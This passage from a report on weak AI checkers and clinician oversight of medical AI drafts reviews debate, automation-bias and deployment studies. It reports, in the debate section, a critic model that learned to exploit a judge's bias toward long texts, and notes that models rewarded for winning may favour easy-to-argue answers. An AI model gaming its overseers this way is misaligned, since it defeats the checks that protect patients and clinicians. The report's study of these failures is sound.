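A more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found that in most settings debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically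 significant.

Adding more judges did not significantly improve the models' accuracy either. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true.

### From code and logic to clinical text

The results from code and logic are most likely to carry over to clinical work where the critic can point to something the judge can check. A critic of a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through the program with that input. Similarly, a critic of a clinical draft can point to a laboratory result that contradicts it. The judge can't check an objection that surgery is too risky for a frail patient in this way, because no single fact settles it. Elasky and colleagues treat the extension to open-ended tasks as a hypothesis.

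Debate may also favour answers that are easy to defend. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can recognise a pattern correctly without being able to explain it. If another answer is easier to argue for, a model rewarded for winning has an incentive to choose that one. This could matter in medicine when a diagnosis rests on the overall appearance of a scan.

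*FindTheFlaws* provides material for testing debate and critique in five areas, including medicine. Experts reviewed long solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones, so researchers can see whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. Most earlier studies checked only whether the verdict was correct. A clinician also needs to know where the error is, because a flag on the wrong sentence may lead them to check a correct passage and leave the real error in place.

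Training a critic to convince the judge can also teach it to exploit the judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every case, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated objection.

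With such limits, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic. The critic also made it harder for the solver to learn to get wrong answers past the judge. With an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic helped. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they barely improved the verdicts in the tests on code and logic.

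None of these experiments measured how many errors in clinical drafts a small judge passes with and without a critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of their study, Elasky and colleagues advise testing both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. A hospital could do this with drafts in which clinicians have marked the errors. It would compare the critic's false acceptances and false alarms with those of the judge alone, then give the judge critiques that misstate the record and count how many it accepts.

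## Experiments on whether clinicians catch what the AI gets wrong

A clinician reads the draft last, whatever the models pass or flag. Clinicians are often weaker checkers in this report's sense, because the model outperforms them on the task itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. In practice, clinicians have an advantage that no model has, because they can examine the patient and ask questions. Most of the experiments below removed that advantage by using written cases or recordings, so clinicians may do better on their own patients.

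### Three experiments from 2026

The lowest catch rate comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), junior clinicians worked through simulated patient encounters using medical information from GPT-4o, some of which was hallucinated. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

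The catch rate alone doesn't show why the clinicians missed so many errors. They may have looked for errors and failed to recognise them, or they may have trusted the information and not looked. A checker could help clinicians who didn't look by pointing to the suspicious sentence, but those who looked and failed to recognise the error might not be able to tell whether the checker's flag was right.

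*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians were offered recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

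The physicians given error-free advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. Flawed advice also lowered a broader score for diagnostic reasoning by 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the diagnosis rates cover all six cases and the whole drop came from the three with errors, the physicians given flawed advice got about 62% of those three right.

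The trial can't show whether training made a difference, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. Ashoo takes it as evidence that training made no difference, but it shows only that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

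The third experiment examined whether people notice when a reliable system begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also displayed a sound wave from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign of a malfunction.

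The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with it on 41.7% of those recordings. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

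Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this to protect them, because they would already have formed a view, but in the last block this group scored 52.1%, while the group that saw the recommendation first scored 64.6%. Scores varied widely within the groups, and a 95% interval for the difference, calculated from that spread, runs from about −2 to 27 points, so the result is not good evidence that forming a view first does harm.

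The ratings may explain why answering first failed to help. As the AI got worse, participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Their self-confidence dropped before their trust did, so they apparently doubted their own hearing first when they disagreed with the AI. A clinician who disagrees with a draft that a checker has approved would have two reasons to doubt their own judgment.

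In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants would have scored 90% by always following it. They scored 81.5% because, like a weak model checking a strong one, they rejected too many correct answers.

### Experience protects some readers

An earlier experiment on breast X-rays, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), found that wrong suggestions make even experts less accurate. In it, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion using what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately had it suggest the wrong category for some mammograms. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that moderately experienced readers did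 little better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, with 24.8% accuracy. The review also describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

Two smaller studies found that experience protected clinicians almost completely from the AI's errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented written breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. In the malignant cases, the ten junior residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. The ten senior residents chose correctly 88% of the time with right estimates and 96% with wrong ones. Each percentage is based on 25 decisions, so the seniors' apparent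 improvement with wrong estimates could easily be chance.

The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the seniors noticed. Their median confidence in the AI's figure fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the juniors' fell from 4 to 3. The seniors, too, might have missed a smaller error. The case descriptions also stated the imaging findings in words, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment had to find them in the image.

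The second study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, concerns false alarms. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspicious spots. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

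The earlier calculations counted a false alarm only as extra reading for the clinician. These results suggest that a false alarm can also lead a less experienced clinician to change something that was right. A small checker with a high false alarm rate could therefore lead to errors in drafts that were correct, particularly if junior doctors handle the flags.

### What explanations and citations change

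Whether it helps to show clinicians a reason with each AI verdict depends partly on the form of the explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own, and the researchers left them in place.

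| Form of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses the radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning clearly gave the best results, and the paper concludes that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that conclusion, because radiologists who read the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. Radiologists repeated GPT-4's error most often when they saw the ranked list, even though a list of alternatives might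 be expected to encourage doubt.

Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning, on one more case than with the diagnosis alone and three more than with the list. On cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. The reasoning had no significant advantage on these cases, though the researchers note that this comparison excludes cases where the support made the most difference. A regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, still favoured the reasoning.

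Other experiments are less encouraging. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not improve accuracy significantly compared with no explanation. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

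Citations should be a better safeguard than explanations, because a clinician can compare them with the claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

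The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But CORA alone was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so the physicians would probably have scored higher if they had always adopted its answer.

The cases that matter most for checking are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

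Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations, and the physicians rated them after reading CORA's answer. Physicians who had already changed their minds because of the answer may therefore have rated the passages more generously. But if the citations did change physicians' minds, showing source passages can do harm as well as good. A claim-by-claim checker that returns "Supported" with a relevant but insufficient passage could lead a clinician to abandon a justified doubt.

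### When the check finds nothing

The experiments so far mainly concern automation bias, in which a clinician follows a wrong output, for example by changing a correct dose because a checker flagged it. False reassurance is a different problem, in which the checker passes a wrong dose without comment and a clinician who would otherwise have looked it up doesn't.

Automation bias and false reassurance need different experiments. Comparing how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice can reveal automation bias. Measuring false reassurance requires a group that reads the same drafts without any check, to see whether clinicians with the check catch fewer of the errors it missed.

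Computer-aided detection in mammography is the closest case that researchers have measured in this way. The software marks suspicious features, so an unmarked area is like an unflagged claim. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that when the software left a cancer unmarked, readers who used it were more likely to miss the cancer than readers who worked without it. Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, but notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies.

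The model by Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi discussed earlier already allowed for cancers that both the software and the reader find hard to detect. The later experiment suggests that the software's failure to mark a cancer can also make the reader more likely to miss it. If so, measuring the errors each makes when working alone would underestimate how many cancers both miss.

Searching an image for something faint differs from comparing a sentence with a record, so the size of the effect may not carry over to clinical text. A hypothetical example can still show its possible consequences. Suppose a clinician catches 40 of 100 errors without a checker and corrects 90% of the errors that a checker flags. A weak checker with the 71% false acceptance rate from the earlier example flags 29 of the 100 errors, and a good one flags 80.

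| How carefully the clinician reads what the checker passed | Errors caught with the weak checker | Errors caught with the good checker |
|---|---|---|
| As before (catches 40%) | 55 | 80 |
| Half as effectively (catches 20%) | 40 | 76 |
| Not at all | 26 | 72 |

The weak checker's benefit disappears if clinicians catch half as many of the errors in the text it passes. If their catch rate falls further, patients are worse off than with no check. The good checker still helps even if clinicians stop reading the text it passes.

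The harm from false reassurance also depends on how many errors clinicians catch on their own. If they catch only 16 of 100, roughly the rate in the study of junior clinicians, even the weak checker raises the total to 26 without any further reading. False reassurance is therefore most harmful when a weak checker makes a careful clinician less attentive. The table assumes that clinicians find the errors the checker missed as easily as the others, which is probably too optimistic if both find the same cases hard.

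### Why a pass might lead to less reading

Reading less after a check makes sense if the check removes most errors, because the time is better spent elsewhere. It does harm when the reader overestimates the check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check AI drafts. It proves that the fewer errors the worker expects, the less time they spend checking, whatever the relation between reading time and errors found.

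The simplest case assumes that each minute of reading finds a fixed share of the errors that remain. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and let the chance of missing that error after s minutes be e^(−as), where a measures how quickly the reader finds errors. If a missed error costs as much as L minutes of work, the total cost of a draft is

s + L × q × e^(−as).

The reading time that minimises this cost is ln(aLq) / a, as long as q is above 1 / (aL). At that reading time, the share of drafts in which the worker misses an error is 1 / (aL), whatever the value of q. A worker who knows the error rate therefore reads a better model's drafts more quickly and misses as many errors as before. If workers find errors at a less regular pace as they read, the paper's calculations suggest that they miss slightly more errors with better models.

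With a = 0.5 and L = 200, errors get through in 1% of drafts. When 10% of drafts contain an error, the clinician reads each draft for 4.6 minutes. The weak checker from the earlier example lowers the error rate among passed drafts only to 8.1%. If the clinician believes the rate is 2.4%, as it would be with the good checker, they read each passed draft for about 1.8 minutes, and 3.4% of those drafts reach patients with an error. That is more than three times the rate without the checker, even though the checker removed some errors.

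This example describes a rational reader with one false belief, but real clinicians also get tired and interrupted. The paper tested some of its predictions on AI reviewers, and those tests can't show how people behave. The calculation still suggests telling clinicians, as a practical precaution, how many errors the checker misses on drafts like theirs, as well as its overall accuracy.

Studies outside medicine give some indication of how people treat a "verified" label. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles based on data with an AI tool that labelled claims as verified or misleading. The tool labelled only 12 of the 29 misleading claims as misleading. The participants caught 15 and mostly classified the rest as verified. Thirteen of the 22 mainly let the AI go first and then made the decision themselves. Participants corrected a few of the tool's misses,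 but the study had no group without the tool, so people may have missed some of the remaining claims without it too.

In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students used AI-written study materials that an expert had checked and labelled. Their accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves, and that they trusted it because they knew the expert. People might trust a label from an anonymous small model less. The paper also warns that people may keep trusting a label after the checking has become superficial, for instance because the amount of material has grown faster than the time available to check it. A hospital that switched to a stronger generator but kept the same small checker would face a similar risk, since the label would look the same even if the checker missed a larger share of errors.

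*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their classification, their reasons included that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The paper suggests that these changes in confidence may reflect "passive reassurance", because they don't require another look at the image.

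### A traffic light from three other models

One randomised trial tested a signal much like the one a checker would give. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 AI-trained physicians to assess six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly resembles that of the *NEJM AI* experiment, but here both groups received flawed advice and only one also received help in judging it.

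The treatment group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical benchmarks. They also saw a rating and a coloured light for the specific recommendation, based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange meant that it was at least that high but below 100%. Green required complete agreement and still came with a warning to be careful.

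The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the earlier trial, though that trial used an older version of ChatGPT. This is good evidence that a second opinion from other models can help clinicians resist a model's errors.

The average is weaker evidence about false reassurance, because it combines cases where the light was a useful warning with any cases where it wrongly suggested that the advice was sound. It also combines the effects of the two cues, so the light alone may have contributed less than 7.6 points. To measure the effect of a mistaken green light, researchers would have to compare how clinicians respond to the same flawed recommendation with a green light and with no light.

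The errors were also planted, so the three models probably gave low ratings to many of the flawed recommendations. Other models are more likely to share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own. With those errors, the light would be green or orange more often when the advice was wrong, and the benefit could shrink or reverse.

A signal about the particular case, such as a red light, may also work better than a general warning because it shows which recommendation deserves extra time. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. Those students already gave little weight to ChatGPT's advice, so the warnings may have had little trust to reduce.

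### Where aids made clinicians more accurate

The strongest evidence for computer aids comes from tasks where the aid points to something the clinician can then look at. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and detected 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

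The trial also offers evidence on false reassurance. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI did not flag them, more women would have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Radiologists may still have missed more of the cancers that the AI rated as harmless, as in the 2004 experiment, but any such losses did not outweigh the gains. This is consistent with the table above, where the good checker helped even when clinicians stopped reading what it passed.

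In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without the aid fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Other changes over the same period could explain part of that fall. If the AI caused it, routine use could gradually weaken doctors' ability to catch what the AI misses.

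Results for medical reasoning are mixed. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares two trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). In the second, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). *AI Consilium* summarises a later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians who form a view first may therefore still get good results when the AI is reliable, although doing so gave no protection when the heart-sound system failed.

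In the management trial, physicians did better with the advice but also spent about two more minutes per case. It's unclear whether they needed that time to benefit from the advice, but if a hospital introduces a checker to save time, clinicians may lose the minutes they would have spent examining the checker's output.

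## What is known from systems in clinical use

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, but in live care nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong. Many studies of working systems therefore measure time, workload or satisfaction instead. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports on a trial by Lukac and colleagues of two AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. The scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

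None of the studies below measures how often a weaker model misses a stronger model's errors in live care. The closest evidence comes from doctors who checked a model's drafts in an emergency department, and from a model that checked clinicians' notes in Kenya.

### Errors that doctors removed and errors they left

A trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, counted the errors that doctors missed in the AI-drafted discharge documents they signed. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates. For the other group, an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the documents, and doctors reviewed them before signing. The analysis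 covers 117 cases, 59 with templates and 58 with the model.

The model had made 22 additions that the record didn't support, and doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected only 6. They missed 18% of the unsupported additions and 73% of the wrong expansions. The numbers are small, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from them don't overlap (7% to 39% and 52% to 87%, if each error is treated as independent).

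A likely reason for the difference is that an unsupported addition stands out to a doctor who has just treated the child. But a wrong expansion replaces a term that belongs in the note, so the sentence still reads normally. For example, "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or for multiple sclerosis, and either would look plausible in a family history. To notice the mistake, the doctor has to go back to the original abbreviation and ask what its writer meant.

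A second model might not catch this kind of error. The record contains only the abbreviation, so a checker that expands it in the same wrong way would mark the claim as supported. A list of the hospital's own abbreviations might catch more of these errors than a small language model, and cost less.

The errors left in the final records did little measurable harm. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in any of the 117 records as seriously consequential, and families in both groups understood the instructions about equally well. But only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, and finding no serious errors in that few is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

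### Why counting edits does not measure safety

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors described above were still there when they signed. A hospital that tracked only the percentage of drafts edited might overestimate how carefully its doctors were reading.

An edit count gives a change of style the same weight as a corrected dose. And if the count falls by half after a hospital installs a new generator, the new drafts may be better, or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely.

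Yesil recommends software that compares the model's unedited drafts with the signed records. This would show which passages reviewers kept, but someone would still have to check those passages against the patient's record to find out which were wrong.

### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

The largest body of evidence on automated checks in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

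Here GPT-4o checks notes written by clinicians, and it may know more medicine than they do. The results help us understand how clinicians respond to flags, but they can't show whether a weak model can check a strong one.

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of its responses from July to September 2024. Fifty responses (3.4%) contained hallucinations. Fourteen of these involved drug names or abbreviations, which were also a weak point in the emergency department. In one case, the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is expected at Nairobi's altitude.

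The physicians judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. At least 65 of those contained no hallucination, so a checker that looked only for invented content would have missed most of them. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result of the advice.

Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). The physicians also found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes. After reading the advice, the clinicians fully or partly removed the risk in only 118 of these (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful than on helpful advice.

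That comparison may exaggerate the difference. When the researchers re-examined the responses rated as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Such an endorsement is a false acceptance. A clinician can "follow" it without changing anything, whereas following helpful advice required a busy clinician to be persuaded to change a decision.

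### From a button to a traffic light

Clinicians used the first version in fewer than half of their consultations during those three months. Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. A green tick means that the model found no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

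The team put much of its work into avoiding unnecessary alerts. In early tests, the model issued red alerts for details of medical history that Penda's clinicians don't routinely record, so the team relaxed the threshold. Penda also considered a fast response more important than the extra ability of models that reason at length, because clinicians find it awkward to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient. A hospital might choose a weaker checker for the same reason, even if it could afford a stronger one.

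The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025 and randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. Physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, presents these two figures on its website. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference was not significant.

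The researchers also had language models rate the records. In GPT-4.1's ratings, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 19% and treatment errors by 22%, more than the physicians found. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company and may apply similar criteria to a record, so notes revised in response to GPT-4o's feedback would tend to score well with GPT-4.1. A hospital that used a related model to evaluate its checker could overestimate the benefit in the same way.

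### What clinicians did with the flags

Penda used a measure called "left in red" to track how often clinicians left a problem unresolved. It is the share of visits in which the model's last verdict on at least one part of the record was red. The tool also ran silently in the comparison group, logging the colours those clinicians would have seen.

Showing clinicians a correct alert was not enough to make them act on it. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who didn't, though Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound. The staff then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. After these changes, the share of visits left in red fell substantially.

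However, the same model issues the alert and determines whether the clinician has resolved it. If the model is wrong about a drug and the clinician defers to it, the light changes from red to green and the score improves. The score measures how far clinicians comply with the model and can't reveal the model's mistakes.

### A trial with nearly 10,000 patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the traffic-light version, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers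 telephoned the patients, and a panel of physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the first group but 9% of those in the second. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, which favoured the tool, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08. The tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one extra.

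The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, and reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But most primary care patients recover even if their plan wasn't ideal, so the benefit of better plans is hard to detect by counting failures within two weeks.

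An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 responses that had produced red alerts:

| | Number of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in 716. In at least 289 of those 716 cases, the clinician had followed the advice partly, even if the 716 include every case where the clinician followed it fully or not at all. So in many cases, clinicians acted on the alert but didn't do enough. This may be partly because the trial, unlike the earlier study, added no incentives to use the tool.

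The share of alerts with unsafe advice, 4.2%, is not a false alarm rate, because a safe suggestion can still be an unnecessary interruption. The review provides even less information about false acceptances, because it covered only red alerts and so excluded any wrong prescription that received a green tick.

Some flags clearly helped. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer said she would have missed an infant's abnormal heart sound without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates that a flag is most useful when the clinician can check it directly, here with a stethoscope.

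### Products that check another model's output

Several companies sell software that checks text from a model, which is closer to the pipeline considered here. MDCalc, known for its medical calculators, launched CrossCover in November 2026. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as sitting between the clinician and a separate AI application. CrossCover removes identifying details from the clinician's question, and its CrossCheck feature then compares the application's answer with established medical evidence.

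Yesil's account doesn't include the size of any model behind CrossCheck or the share of wrong answers CrossCheck misses. The system's design suggests that it could find errors that medical evidence contradicts, such as a wrong standard dose. Detecting that an answer relies on last week's kidney test would require access to the patient's record.

Hippocratic AI, whose systems talk to patients by telephone, described a system called Polaris in a 2024 paper. One model conducts the conversation while several specialist models support it on matters such as medications and laboratory results. The company says the models have about one trillion parameters in total. Nurses and physicians posed as patients and rated the conversations. These ratings measure how well the models work together, but not what share of the main model's errors the support models miss.

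In a 2025 white paper, Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, reported that its own detector caught 97% of unsupported claims in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o (false acceptance rates of 3% and 18%). If these results hold in use, a specialised checker can do much better than a capable general one, as the training experiments with small checkers also suggested. But the company ran the test itself, and a catch rate doesn't measure how often a detector flags claims that are supported.

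### Oversight after launch

A product can perform differently than it did in testing once a hospital updates the generator, the checker or its own procedures. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. In response, the reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

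Yesil concludes that hospitals have no such oversight, but the review can't establish that. A study may not mention a safety committee that exists, and 12 studies are a small sample. Penda is a counterexample, since its clinical leaders could inspect the inputs, verdicts and final notes from more than 8,000 model calls a day. The review does show that little has been published about what happens after launch.

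Voluntary reports from clinicians can't fill the gap. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant based on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 at a European university hospital. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months, but they gave less feedback than the pilot group had. Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring. Even diligent users can report only the errors they notice, and the errors they miss matter most for measuring false acceptance.

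### What a hospital would have to log

To measure a checker's misses, a hospital needs to be able to reconstruct what each model and each person saw and did.

| What to keep | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The generator's unedited draft and version | How often the generator is wrong, and whether an update changed this |
| The parts of the record that the checker received | Whether a miss came from the search or from the checker's judgement |
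| The verdict on every claim, with the checker's version and prompt | Error rates for each version of the checker |
| Whether the clinician opened the flag, and the time spent on the draft | Whether clinicians read passed drafts less carefully |
| The signed document | Which errors survived |
| Independent verdicts on a random sample that includes passed drafts | The false acceptance rate |

The log should include the prompt because, in the German audit of letters to cancer patients, changing the prompt more than tripled a checker's miss rate. The last row takes the most work, but the false acceptance rate can't be calculated without it.

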